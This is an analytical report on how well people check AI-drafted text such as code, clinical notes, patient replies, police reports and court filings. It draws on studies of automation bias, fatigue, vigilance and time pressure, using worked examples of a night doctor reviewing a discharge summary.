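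Reverts could stay flat while people review less for several reasons. The AI tools may make fewer mistakes than the developers did, automated tests or AI reviewers may catch what people used to catch, or there may be faults nobody has found. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't show what share of mistakes human reviewers caught, before or after AI.

Review became thinner because there was much more code to read. Reviewers did not seem to single out AI-authored code for a lighter check. Compared with other changes by the same developer in the same month, AI-authored changes were about as likely to get a human review, received 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge.

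Studies of other projects give mixed results on whether AI-written code gets less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very prolific people may have caused it.

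*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that people made with AI in open-source projects were closed without explicit review. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than human ones. It takes this as a sign that reviewers engage more with the agents' pull requests, but the reviewers may also have had more to object to.

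### Inspecting with a chatbot's help

An experiment on software requirements comes closer to measuring detection. Requirements are written statements of what a program must do, and inspectors read them for "smells", which are signs of a possible defect. One smell is a phrase such as "if possible", which leaves unclear whether the feature is compulsory. Another is a pair of requirements that give different numbers for the same thing.

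In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) had 34 engineering students in Florence inspect two documents a week apart. Each document contained about 40 requirements for a simple video game, with about 20 planted or existing smells. Half of the students used ChatGPT only for the first document, and the other half used it only for the second. The students had no time limit.

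The students were more accurate without the chatbot, scoring about 8% higher on average on a measure that penalizes both missed smells and false alarms. The chatbot didn't save them any time either. Broccia and colleagues suggest that some students left part of the inspection to ChatGPT instead of reading closely.

The uncertainty ranges for the two conditions overlap, so the true difference could be small or absent. Students who began without ChatGPT improved by about 12% between sessions, compared with about 7% for those who began with it. Broccia and colleagues interpret this as a sign that early use slows learning, but with only two groups and two sessions, the experiment can't cleanly separate the effect of having ChatGPT from the effect of having had it the week before.

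The students used AI to help them inspect documents that the researchers had prepared, so the study also didn't test how people review AI-written drafts. A tired reviewer might use a chatbot in the same way, by pasting in a draft and asking if anything is wrong with it. The experiment gives no reason to expect that this would help a novice find more errors or finish sooner. Experienced inspectors with a newer model might do better.

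### Police reports

Some police software works much like an ambient scribe. It transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and drafts the narrative part of the incident report, which the officer then edits and signs. There seems to be no published figure for the share of errors officers catch in these drafts, so it's unclear how carefully they review them.

A police officer checking an AI-drafted arrest report is in a similar position to a doctor checking the note of her own consultation. If she does it on the same shift, she can remember what happened, and she can check the recording if she doesn't. But like an AI scribe, the software works only from the audio. If she saw a knife on the kitchen table and nobody mentioned it, the draft will leave it out, and she will have to remember it or watch the video to add it.

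Officers also use general chatbots. GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by The Guardian, describes a British detective who had Microsoft Copilot write a victim's personal statement. The case involved a woman whose former husband had threatened her and her children with a knife. The detective gave Copilot a transcript of conversations with her and asked for a tough, emotional statement that would move the judge.

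A reviewer could compare the events in such a statement with the transcript, but only the woman can say whether it expresses what she felt, so an officer can't do the whole check for her. This case is a single second-hand report and doesn't show how often officers do this.

### What makes an error easy to find

The professions differ in how quickly a reviewer can check whether a statement is true. The examples below are invented, except the two medical ones, which come from the night doctor's discharge summary.

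| What the draft contains | Quickest useful check | What that check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A citation to an earlier judgment | Look the case up | Whether the judgment supports the argument |
| Code that calculates a bill | Run tests on it | Situations that nobody thought to test |
| "The driver said he had drunk two beers" | Replay the audio | Anything that nobody said aloud |
| A dose of 50 mg | Open the medication list | A mistake in the list itself |
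| "Dizziness caused by the new tablet" | Often none | – |

The last one is difficult because there may be no record that settles it. To find out whether the tablet caused the dizziness, the doctor might have to ask a colleague who is asleep, or stop the tablet and wait several days.

But the differences within a profession may be as large as those between professions. A doctor can check a dose in seconds, but a lawyer has to read a real judgment to decide whether it supports her argument, and another good lawyer might disagree. In LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors in court filings, 53% were invented citations, 20% were false quotations and 26% were misdescriptions of real cases. The true share of misdescriptions is probably higher, because judges are less likely to notice them.

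Suppose a filing has 20 citations. If it takes a minute to look up each one, a lawyer can check in 20 minutes whether all the cases exist. If it takes 20 minutes to read each judgment, she needs nearly seven hours to check whether they support her argument. Checking that cases exist is also simple enough for software. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson discuss using software for this in the courts in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, and Charlotin has built a reference checker. As models invent fewer cases, a larger share of the remaining errors may be the kind that takes hours to find.

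Professionals don't always check a citation, even when doing so takes only a minute. Lawyers have signed hundreds of filings with citations that a simple search would have exposed. Scientists make the same mistake, though they also know how to look up a reference. Fortune (2026), reporting on Topaz's study of invented references in biomedical research, writes that experts are "no less likely to get duped". These failures could still be a small share of all the drafts that lawyers and scientists check.

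An error in a court filing is more likely to become public than one in a clinical document, because other people can check the filing more easily. The opposing lawyer and the judge can look up a citation as easily as the lawyer who signed it, and the opponent has a good reason to do so. A family doctor who receives a discharge summary usually has no access to the hospital's full chart and no reason to suspect that a dose is wrong. Lawyers could therefore look worse than doctors even if they check more carefully.

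## Why do readers accept long drafts, or leave them unread?

Checking every statement in a long draft can take more time than the reader has, and sometimes more than she would need to write the text herself. Either way, she has a reason to sign the draft after a quick read or to ignore it. People also tend to follow a machine's output even when they have good evidence against it, though most research on this concerns alerts, images and diagnostic advice rather than written drafts.

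### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule says that a check is worth making when

chance of error × chance that the check finds it × harm avoided > checking cost

Checking whether one statement is true takes time and effort. We can compare this with the harm by expressing both in minutes of a doctor's work. The numbers in these examples are invented.

Suppose the night doctor's draft gives the dose of a blood-pressure tablet, and she can check it against the medication list in 15 seconds. Assume that 2% of such doses are wrong, that the check would catch 95% of the wrong ones, and that preventing a wrong dose is worth ten hours (600 minutes) of a doctor's time. The check is then worth 0.02 × 0.95 × 600 = 11.4 minutes, far more than the 15 seconds it takes, so she should do it.

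The draft also has a line of social history, "lives with his daughter". Suppose this is wrong 5% of the time, a check would find 90% of the errors, and an error would confuse the family doctor for about ten minutes. On average, the check would save 0.05 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.45 minutes, or 27 seconds. If it means searching the nursing notes for four minutes, it isn't worth doing, even though the line is more likely to be wrong than the dose.

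That changes if the discharge plan relies on the daughter to give the man his tablets. An error could then do as much harm as a wrong dose, so the same four-minute search would be well worth doing. She therefore can't decide what to check from the type of statement alone.

In practice she doesn't know any of these numbers and has to go by her impression of the software. If she believes that only one dose in 5,000 is wrong, even the 15-second check seems too long, because by her estimate it is worth only about seven seconds of her time. Checking also takes up her own time tonight, whereas any harm would fall on the patient some weeks later. A doctor who gives too little weight to that harm will check less than the rule recommends.

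### Accepting or discarding the whole draft

The rule also applies to a whole draft, but then the reader has another option, which is to write the text herself.

Suppose a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her new tablets, and the software drafts a 150-word reply. The doctor could send it after a 20-second glance, spend three minutes checking and trimming it, or write her own two-sentence answer in two minutes. The doctor has little reason to check the draft, because writing her own answer is faster and just as reliable. If she thinks saving 100 seconds justifies the risk of sending the draft unchecked, she will send it. Otherwise, she will discard it and write her own.

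If a draft takes three minutes to check, one doctor may therefore accept it unchecked while another ignores it and writes her own reply. If checking took one minute, the cautious doctor would do better to check the draft.

The night doctor, by contrast, would have to read four days of chart entries to write the discharge summary herself, which might take 40 minutes. Checking every statement in the draft might take 20 minutes, and she has ten. Discarding the draft would leave the family doctor without a summary, so she will probably read it quickly, check a few things and sign. If this reasoning is right, readers will discard short drafts more often than long ones that condense a lot of material, because short drafts are easier to replace.

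Psychologists have found several ways in which people miss errors they had the time and information to catch. The rule doesn't account for these, because it depends on the reader weighing effort and risk sensibly.

### Automation bias

Researchers first noticed automation bias in aviation. In a widely cited 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained it largely in terms of attention. People who rely on a machine look less closely at the underlying information, and both experts and beginners do this.

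Following a machine's advice is often sensible. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed research on software that supports clinical decisions and noted that in most studies people performed better overall when they used it. But the software also introduces new errors, which its users often fail to recognise.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on physicians' reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

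These radiologists could see the source record, the mammogram itself. Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong. Sánchez cautions that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real products and that no patient depended on the result.

People may respond to a colleague's advice much as they do to an AI's. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, which they believed came from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If this holds for drafts, the night doctor might be almost as likely to sign a summary with a wrong dose when a junior colleague wrote it as when an AI did.

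Another experiment in Sánchez's review may be relevant to omissions. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without its help and 39% with it. They seem to have taken the lack of a prompt as a sign that nothing was there. A doctor might likewise assume that a scan was clear because the summary doesn't mention a lung nodule. This experiment can't show that, though, since the readers were looking at images and the researchers had chosen a set with unusually many errors.

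### Hard checks

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found that people over-rely on machines even when they have only one task, though earlier research had linked over-reliance mainly to doing several tasks at once. The single tasks were typically diagnostic, and the machine's answer was hard to check. Lyell and Coiera suggest that the mental load of the decision matters, and that designers might reduce over-reliance by reducing that load.

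This fits the decision rule, because a harder check takes more effort. But the reviewed studies reported automation bias in very different ways, and few tested for a statistically significant difference from a control condition. The evidence is therefore suggestive, and it predates AI-written drafts.

A later experiment linked checking to errors more directly. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, had participants prescribe medicines with and without computer alerts, and recorded when they consulted a drug reference. Fewer participants opened the relevant reference when the alerts were wrong than when they had no alerts. Participants who spent a smaller share of their time on the references made more errors. The alerts seem to have replaced a check that people would otherwise have made.

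Sánchez suggests a related reason why AI has helped doctors find cancers and polyps more than it has helped them diagnose. A doctor can check a flagged spot on an image by looking at it, but to check a proposed diagnosis she has to redo much of the reasoning. No trial has tested this explanation. If it is right, the night doctor would find "dizziness caused by the new tablet" harder to check than a dose, even if she gave both her full attention.

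Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, studied over-reliance on AI-written text. They recruited 77 people from two universities to answer a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot's help, and planted plausible false information in the chatbot's answers. They logged each person's clicks, scrolling and typing, and compared these logs with how much of the false information ended up in that person's work.

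People who accepted more of the false information often skipped reading the task first and copied whole sections of the chatbot's answer. Those who accepted less read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making people read the task first would help. The less careful participants may have been less interested.

Some participants doubted an answer, asked the chatbot about it, and then accepted the false information anyway. The lawyers in Mata v. Avianca did something similar when they submitted copies, generated by ChatGPT, of judgments it had invented.

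### Rare errors

Readers may also miss errors because they seldom find any. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching pictures for a target missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. A common explanation for this low-prevalence effect is that people who usually find nothing stop looking sooner.

Readers can miss an error even when they decide a check is worth the effort. A reader can open the medication list, look at the right line and still not notice that the dose listed is 25 mg, because the last 50 doses all matched.

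In Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026), Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, predicts that after an ambient scribe has written 49 perfect notes, a doctor won't be fully attentive to the 50th. His prediction is plausible and he knows the tools, but it is not a measurement.

No published experiment seems to have tested the low-prevalence effect on AI-written drafts. Researchers could test it by giving two groups of clinicians the same ten faulty drafts, mixed with ten good ones for one group and 500 for the other. Errors are far more common in existing experiments than they would be in most clinics, because studying rarer errors would require many more participants or much longer sessions. The effect may be weaker for drafts than for pictures, since a reader who is changing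 the wording anyway has a reason to keep paying attention.

### First versions and fluent prose

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a first value or version and adjust it too little. For AI-written text, the best evidence comes from replies to patients. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which six radiation oncologists answered 100 hypothetical patient messages. Their edited AI drafts were longer and more consistent than the replies they wrote on their own.

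So the drafts influenced what the doctors sent, but this doesn't necessarily mean the doctors showed poor judgement. A doctor who has no time to type three sentences of useful advice may be glad to keep them when they are already in the draft. The drafts' influence also doesn't show how many errors the doctors left in, and that number matters because about 7% of the AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

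Anchoring could also protect a reader who forms her own view first, because a wrong draft will then contradict it. But she may also dismiss good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without access to GPT-4. Those with access scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that some physicians had dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, but they didn't test this.

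Many people worry that readers mistake fluent prose for accurate prose. Sánchez calls the concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly. A direct test would put the same false statement in polished and clumsy wording and compare how many readers noticed it in each version.

The radiologists in the mammogram experiment were misled by a bare category from a standard rating scale, so people can be misled without fluent prose. Fluency could still make matters worse, because it removes the broken sentences that used to alert readers to errors in dictated notes. This might happen even if nobody consciously takes good grammar as a sign of good medicine.

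### Faulty advice from a chatbot

A trial in Pakistan tested whether doctors with training in AI would still follow bad advice from a chatbot. Qazi, Ali and colleagues described the plan in *Trust or Verify?* (2025), and the journal NEJM AI published the results in 2026. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual medical references.

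Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in then scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given unmodified advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with unmodified advice, compared with 76.1% in the group with faulty advice.

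These averages cover all six cases, but only three had faulty advice. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the cases with faulty advice was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, around 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the difference among those who read the faulty advice may have been larger.

However, the trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT. The physicians with faulty advice may have done worse because it misled them, which would be automation bias, or only because they lacked the good advice that the others got. The earlier GPT-4 trial gives some reason to favour the first explanation, since access to the model barely improved physicians' scores there. But those physicians had to write their own prompts, and they worked on different cases.

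Sánchez points out another gap in the trial, that every participant had taken the AI course. The trial therefore shows that bad advice could still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training, but not whether the training helped, since an untrained group might have done much worse.

The participants also produced their own answers instead of reviewing drafts. They had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and a written description that contained the relevant facts. The night doctor has less time and a text ready to sign. Both differences probably make it easier for her to accept an error, though she may find a wrong dose easier to check than a wrong diagnosis.

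### Doctors who wrote their own notes

A much larger trial found no sign that doctors copied a chatbot. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. It then gives the specialist a report of the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial included 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China, and about two thirds of the patients used PreA.

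Tao and colleagues looked for automation bias in the specialists' clinical notes. If the specialists were adopting the chatbot's assessments, their notes on PreA patients should have differed from their notes on other patients. A classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, did barely better than chance at telling the two sets of notes apart (it scored 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The researchers also found no significant difference when they compared the notes on history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment separately.

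This is evidence against wholesale copying in a busy clinic, but it can't rule out that doctors accepted particular errors. The researchers didn't plant any errors, and a classifier could easily miss a few wrong facts scattered among hundreds of notes. Copying would also be undetectable where the specialist would have reached the chatbot's conclusion anyway. The reports agreed substantially with the specialists' notes on about two thirds of diagnoses and openly disagreed on very few; for the rest, the specialists had left the relevant part of their notes blank. Either independent judgement or copying could produce this pattern.

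The specialists also spent only about 15 seconds on each report, enough time to read 60 words at an ordinary silent reading speed of 240 words a minute. They may have avoided automation bias partly because they hardly read the text. But 72 of the 111 called PreA useful for their decisions, and most of those 72 valued its diagnostic suggestions, so they can't have ignored it entirely.

Another difference is that PreA's specialists read the report, talked to the patient, and then wrote their own note instead of signing a draft. If the report contained a wrong symptom, the patient could correct it in that conversation. Wachter says writing a note used to remind him of questions he had forgotten to ask, and he suspects that writing takes more thought than reading a draft. The contrast between the two trials fits this idea, but they differ in so many other ways that this explanation is only a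 guess.

### How long a day's drafts take to read

Suppose a doctor has 20 visit notes of 400 words and 15 drafted replies of 150 words to review in a day. That is 10,250 words, which takes about 43 minutes to read once at 240 words a minute. Opening charts, replaying recordings and making corrections would take additional time.

Checking takes much longer. The notes in Asgari's study averaged about 29 sentences, so 20 such notes contain about 580 sentences. At ten seconds a sentence, checking them would take about another 97 minutes, and many sentences take longer.

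AI scribes save little time by comparison. In the study of 8,581 clinicians at five American health systems, those who adopted a scribe saved 16 minutes of documentation time for every eight hours of scheduled patients, according to Medical Economics. That figure presumably already accounts for the time they now spend reviewing notes. If a doctor sees 20 patients in those eight hours, one extra minute of checking per note would add 20 minutes, which is more than the scribe saves her.

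Length matters even more when the time for a draft is fixed. Suppose the doctor gives each note two minutes. Reading 400 words takes 100 seconds, which leaves 20 for checking. If the note had 200 words, she would have 70 seconds to check it, more than three times as long. She would also have fewer statements to check, although the shorter note is only safer if nothing important was left out.

AI scribes write longer notes than clinicians do, and this can create more follow-up work, according to a September 2026 review by Lucas Seuren and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh, reported in Medical Economics. The review also includes anecdotal reports of clinicians who didn't recognise their own notes.

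The review covers 27 articles, only 13 of them empirical, and its analysis of risks relies largely on opinion pieces. It is good evidence that people who study scribes worry about longer notes, but it doesn't establish that reviewers miss more errors in them. Testing that would require placing the same error in a short and a long version of the same note.

### How much of a drafted reply a clinician would keep

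In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth College (2026) estimated how much of an AI-drafted reply a clinician would delete. They compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies to the same patient messages, and trained a language model to look for each of the clinician's sentences in the draft. They counted matching content as text the clinician could keep, the rest of the draft as text to delete, and unmatched sentences in the clinician's reply as text to add.

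The best commercial model in the study was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a prompt that listed the themes a good reply might cover. Only about 20% of the content in its drafts matched the clinicians' replies, so a clinician would have deleted the other 80%. The drafts contained only 43% of what clinicians wanted to say, so she would also have had to write more than half of her reply herself. For smaller models without special preparation, only 6% to 12% of the content matched.

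But a mismatch may reflect a difference of opinion rather than a mistake. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as the draft for another, only 26% of it matched. Clinicians tell patients such different things that even a competent colleague's draft would need heavy editing by this measure. The 80% therefore includes both poor content and differences of opinion, and the model did only a little worse than a human colleague.

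The drafts also had a different purpose from the clinicians' replies. Drafts from the smaller, unprepared models offered a medical assessment 89% of the time and a treatment plan 82% of the time, compared with 34% and 19% for clinicians. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, compared with 2% for these models.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet while she got used to the medicine, but a physician asked if she could be pregnant. Editing the draft would not have helped much, because the useful reply was a question it didn't contain.

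Clinicians' replies in the study's three sets of test messages averaged 53 to 70 words. Seegmiller and colleagues cite other studies that found AI drafts tend to be longer, and warn that the extra length may be a mental burden. They did not measure how long anyone took to edit a draft. Dartmouth's article says physicians may spend more time editing replies than they would writing them, but lists actual editing time as a subject for future work.

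The article also makes the study sound larger than it was. The researchers had 146,000 conversations, but they set aside nearly all of them for training models and tested the drafts on 700 messages. They tested the commercial models on only 100 of these, which were partly synthetic. No clinician in the study received an AI draft while answering a real patient.

Physicians who work with Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, say that drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages. Burdick thinks a doctor who has to edit 75% of a draft may be better off starting again, and guesses that she needs to be editing less than 30% to benefit substantially. If he is right, even the best drafts in the study needed so much editing that a doctor should discard them. However, deleting a paragraph takes a second and rewriting one takes a minute, so the share of text she changes is a poor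 guide to the time she spends.

### Reading time and unused drafts

Earlier research with older software measured the time physicians spent. Hu and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Ming Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies to patients, in which some physicians had access to GPT-4 drafts. These physicians spent significantly more time reading, took no less time to reply, and sent significantly longer replies.

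The physicians may have spent longer reading because they were checking the drafts, or just because there was more to read. Either way, they didn't make up the time by writing faster. The longer replies also give patients more to read, and patients may miss the one sentence that tells them what to do.

Clinicians can avoid most of this burden by ignoring the drafts, and most of the time they did. Hu and colleagues report three pilots in live record systems, where clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In the second pilot, use later rose to 35.8%, after the hospital had added 17 nurses to the 27 physicians already taking part. The increase may reflect who was answering more than the quality of the drafts, since nurses in another of the pilots were also keener on the tool than physicians were. A later review, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*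 (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), describes the same pattern of low use, near-universal editing and inconsistent time savings across 35 studies of AI-drafted replies.

A draft may go unused because the clinician phoned the patient instead, recognised the question and typed her usual answer, or never looked at the draft. Clinicians who commented on the drafts complained about their tone, relevance and accuracy. Some in Tai-Seale's study said the drafts were too nice and recommended visits too readily.

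Low use also doesn't mean that the drafts were worthless. In the pilot with 20% use, clinicians spent as long on messages as before but reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. They may have found editing a draft less tiring than writing from scratch. They may also have felt better because they expected the tool to help. The pilot compared the same people before and after they got the tool, so it can't distinguish between these two effects.

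Errors in a draft don't reach patients if clinicians don't use it. In the pilot that went from 17.5% to 35.8%, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts unchanged or nearly unchanged. Physicians in Biro's simulation sent faulty replies unedited far more often than that, so the simulation may overstate how often such errors reach patients. But clinicians probably use the drafts that look right, and a draft with a plausible error looks as good to them as a correct one.

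## What do fatigue and time pressure do to checking?

Long spells of monitoring and tight deadlines both seem to make people worse at catching a machine's mistakes, but the evidence on sleep loss is less consistent. In one experiment, people who had been awake all night checked a machine's output more carefully than rested people did. No study seems to have measured how well tired clinicians check AI-written drafts, so the evidence comes from other tasks.

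Suppose the night doctor opens the discharge summary at 4 a.m., after 20 hours awake. The body clock also makes people sleepiest at this time of night, even if they slept well the day before. She has been reading charts for two hours without a break, and her next patient arrives in ten minutes.

Sleep loss, time of night, time on task and deadline pressure can each occur without the others. A colleague who slept all afternoon can be checking drafts at 4 a.m. without having lost any sleep. A well-rested doctor may have spent two hours checking drafts by 11 a.m., or may have only ten minutes to check one.

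### Sleep loss and time of night

Sleep loss makes attention unsteady. Someone who has been awake too long responds to most signals almost as fast as usual, but now and then fails to respond for a second or more. Sleepiness in the early hours makes these lapses more likely. A doctor who has just woken from a nap may also be slow and muddled for a while. Most laboratory studies have used simple reaction tests, so it is less clear how much sleep loss harms complex work such as comparing two documents.

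During a review, a lapse could mean the doctor looks at "25 mg" in the chart and "50 mg" in the draft without registering the difference. She may also forget a number when switching screens. Lapses are probably even more likely to make her miss an omission, because she has to remember something from the chart while reading a draft that doesn't mention it.

Sleep loss can also make it harder to change one's mind. Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes a laboratory study at Washington State University in which sleep-deprived people had trouble adapting when the information changed. Suppose the draft summary says the patient had pneumonia, but a chart entry from the third day shows the team changed the diagnosis to heart failure. A sleep-deprived doctor might read that entry and still leave "pneumonia" in the summary. However, according to *Sleep loss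 hinders decision making in high risk situations*, the study had only 26 participants, and the 13 in the sleep-loss group stayed awake for 62 hours, about three times as long as the night doctor.

Juliane Reichenbach, Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, psychologists in Berlin, found in 2011 that tired people relied less on a machine, the opposite of what the findings above suggest. They had 32 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system. When a part failed, an automated aid named the cause, and the students could open the relevant readings to confirm it before ordering a repair. Each student did one session in the daytime and another between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake.

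The aid gave 36 correct diagnoses over the two sessions before giving a wrong one late in the second. Seven of the 16 students who saw the wrong diagnosis during the day accepted it, compared with one of the 16 who saw it at night. If sleepiness made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

The students' behaviour before the wrong diagnosis fits this result. At night they spent an average of 22.7 seconds checking a diagnosis, compared with 19.6 in the daytime, and opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92%. Reichenbach and her colleagues think the students knew they were impaired and tried harder to compensate. This had drawbacks, because the students rated the night session as more effortful and were slower at a side task. A night doctor who puts the same effort into checking a draft might take longer to answer her pager.

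The experiment is a good reason not to assume that sleepy reviewers are careless. But the researchers had warned the students that the aid could be wrong, and every reading was one click away. Each student also saw only one wrong diagnosis. In the night sessions, the students were both short of sleep and working in the early hours, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Reichenbach and her colleagues suggest that people may take this extra care only when their workload is fairly low, and the night doctor's is not. She may also be on her fifth night in a row and less able to make an extra effort than a student who is paid €150 to stay up once.

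One version of the aid carried out the repair as well as naming the fault. When the researchers switched it off for the last part of a session, the students who had used this version had more trouble working by hand at night than in the daytime. A doctor who discards an AI draft and writes her own summary might likewise find this harder at 4 a.m. than at noon.

### Time on task

Even well-rested people can lose attention when they do the same monitoring task for too long. They detect fewer rare signals as the task goes on, an effect called the vigilance decrement. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in 1948, after the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed targets late in a watch. His participants spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small, equal steps. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which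 happened occasionally. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour.

Psychologists still disagree about why this happens. One explanation is that people learn how rare the signals are and become less willing to report a doubtful one, although they can see it as well as before. A reviewer might half notice that a dose looks odd and let it go. Another is that people's minds wander because the task is dull. But participants often describe monitoring as hard and stressful, which led Joel Warm and colleagues to argue in 2008 that it uses up mental capacity faster than people can restore it. A more recent view is that people still have the capacity but become less willing to use it on this task instead of something else.

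If boredom is the problem, a doctor who rewrites sentences in a draft as she goes should stay more alert than one who only reads it. But if monitoring is exhausting, the extra work of rewriting might tire her sooner.

Mackworth's task was also quite different from reading. A double jump lasted only a moment, whereas a wrong dose stays on the page until someone changes it. The reader sets her own pace, can reread a line, and sees new material in every draft. Raja Parasuraman reported in 1979 that people's ability to tell a signal from a non-signal declined mainly in tasks where events came quickly and they had to compare each one with something in memory. A reviewer who compares a draft with a chart on another screen relies on memory, but she has to work fast only when she is short of time. The decline is therefore probably smaller for an unhurried reader than for Mackworth's participants.

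She may, however, become less thorough by opening the chart less often. Reichenbach's experiment offers some sign of this. The seven daytime students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had checked less and less as the session went on. When that diagnosis appeared, they opened an average of 61.5% of the readings they needed, while the nine who rejected it opened all of them. Time on task may not be the cause, though, because these students had also seen the aid get everything right until then, which gave them good reason to trust it more.

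Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, found no decline over a session in how readers judged AI-assisted writing. He had 21 people write opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot's help, first warning roughly half of them that detection software would scan the result. He then showed 251 judges pairs of these texts, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and asked which one a human had written. They chose the unwarned writer's text 45.9% of the time early in their sessions, 45.7% in the middle and 46.0% at the end.

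This is weak evidence about checking. The judges assessed about eight pairs each on average, too few to tire most people. In about three quarters of their responses, they decided from 150-word previews without opening either full text. They had no source record to compare the texts with, and in most cases there was no right answer, because nearly all the writers had used the chatbot. Judges could also leave if they got bored, and they completed only 76 of the 315 sessions they started, so the late responses may come from the people who were still interested.

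### Deadlines

A deadline can make a reviewer catch fewer errors even if her attention is perfect. Suppose the night doctor's summary has 800 words and makes 60 claims. Reading it once at 240 words a minute takes 200 seconds, which leaves 400 seconds of her ten minutes. If each check takes 15 seconds, she can check 26 claims and has to take the other 34 on trust.

Sleep loss could make this worse. Reichenbach's sleepy students compensated by taking about 16% longer over each check. If the night doctor did the same, she might catch more of the errors in the claims she checked, but she would get through only 23. A tired reviewer can compensate this way only if she has time to spare, so sleep loss and a deadline may do more harm together than studies of each alone would suggest.

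Under time pressure, people also tend to look at less information and concentrate on whatever seems most important. This may be sensible for the night doctor if she checks the doses first. The search for omissions is likely to suffer most, because it takes longest. She may also correct errors less well. If she doubts a sentence but has no time to find the right value, she can delete it, but then she risks an omission instead of a wrong value.

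The most relevant experiment on deadlines comes from pathology. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology staff, including pathologists and trainees, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable if a sample contains too few tumour cells. The participants first judged 20 images without AI. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

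Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias only when a participant's initial estimate, made without AI, was on the correct side of a 25% cut-off and the participant moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%. Nineteen of these were under the countdown and 19 were not, so the deadline made no difference to how often it happened.

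The 7% understates how often people accept bad advice, because the 560 estimates include many for which the AI was right. But estimates of this kind vary a lot, and nobody repeated the task without AI, so some participants might have crossed the cut-off on a second look anyway. With 280 estimates in each deadline condition, the countdown could also have raised or lowered the rate by about four percentage points without showing a clear effect.

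When participants did follow the AI to the wrong side, their answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. They may be right, but there were only 19 such cases in each condition, and the errors varied widely. The difference of about eight points has a standard error of about six, so it could easily be due to chance.

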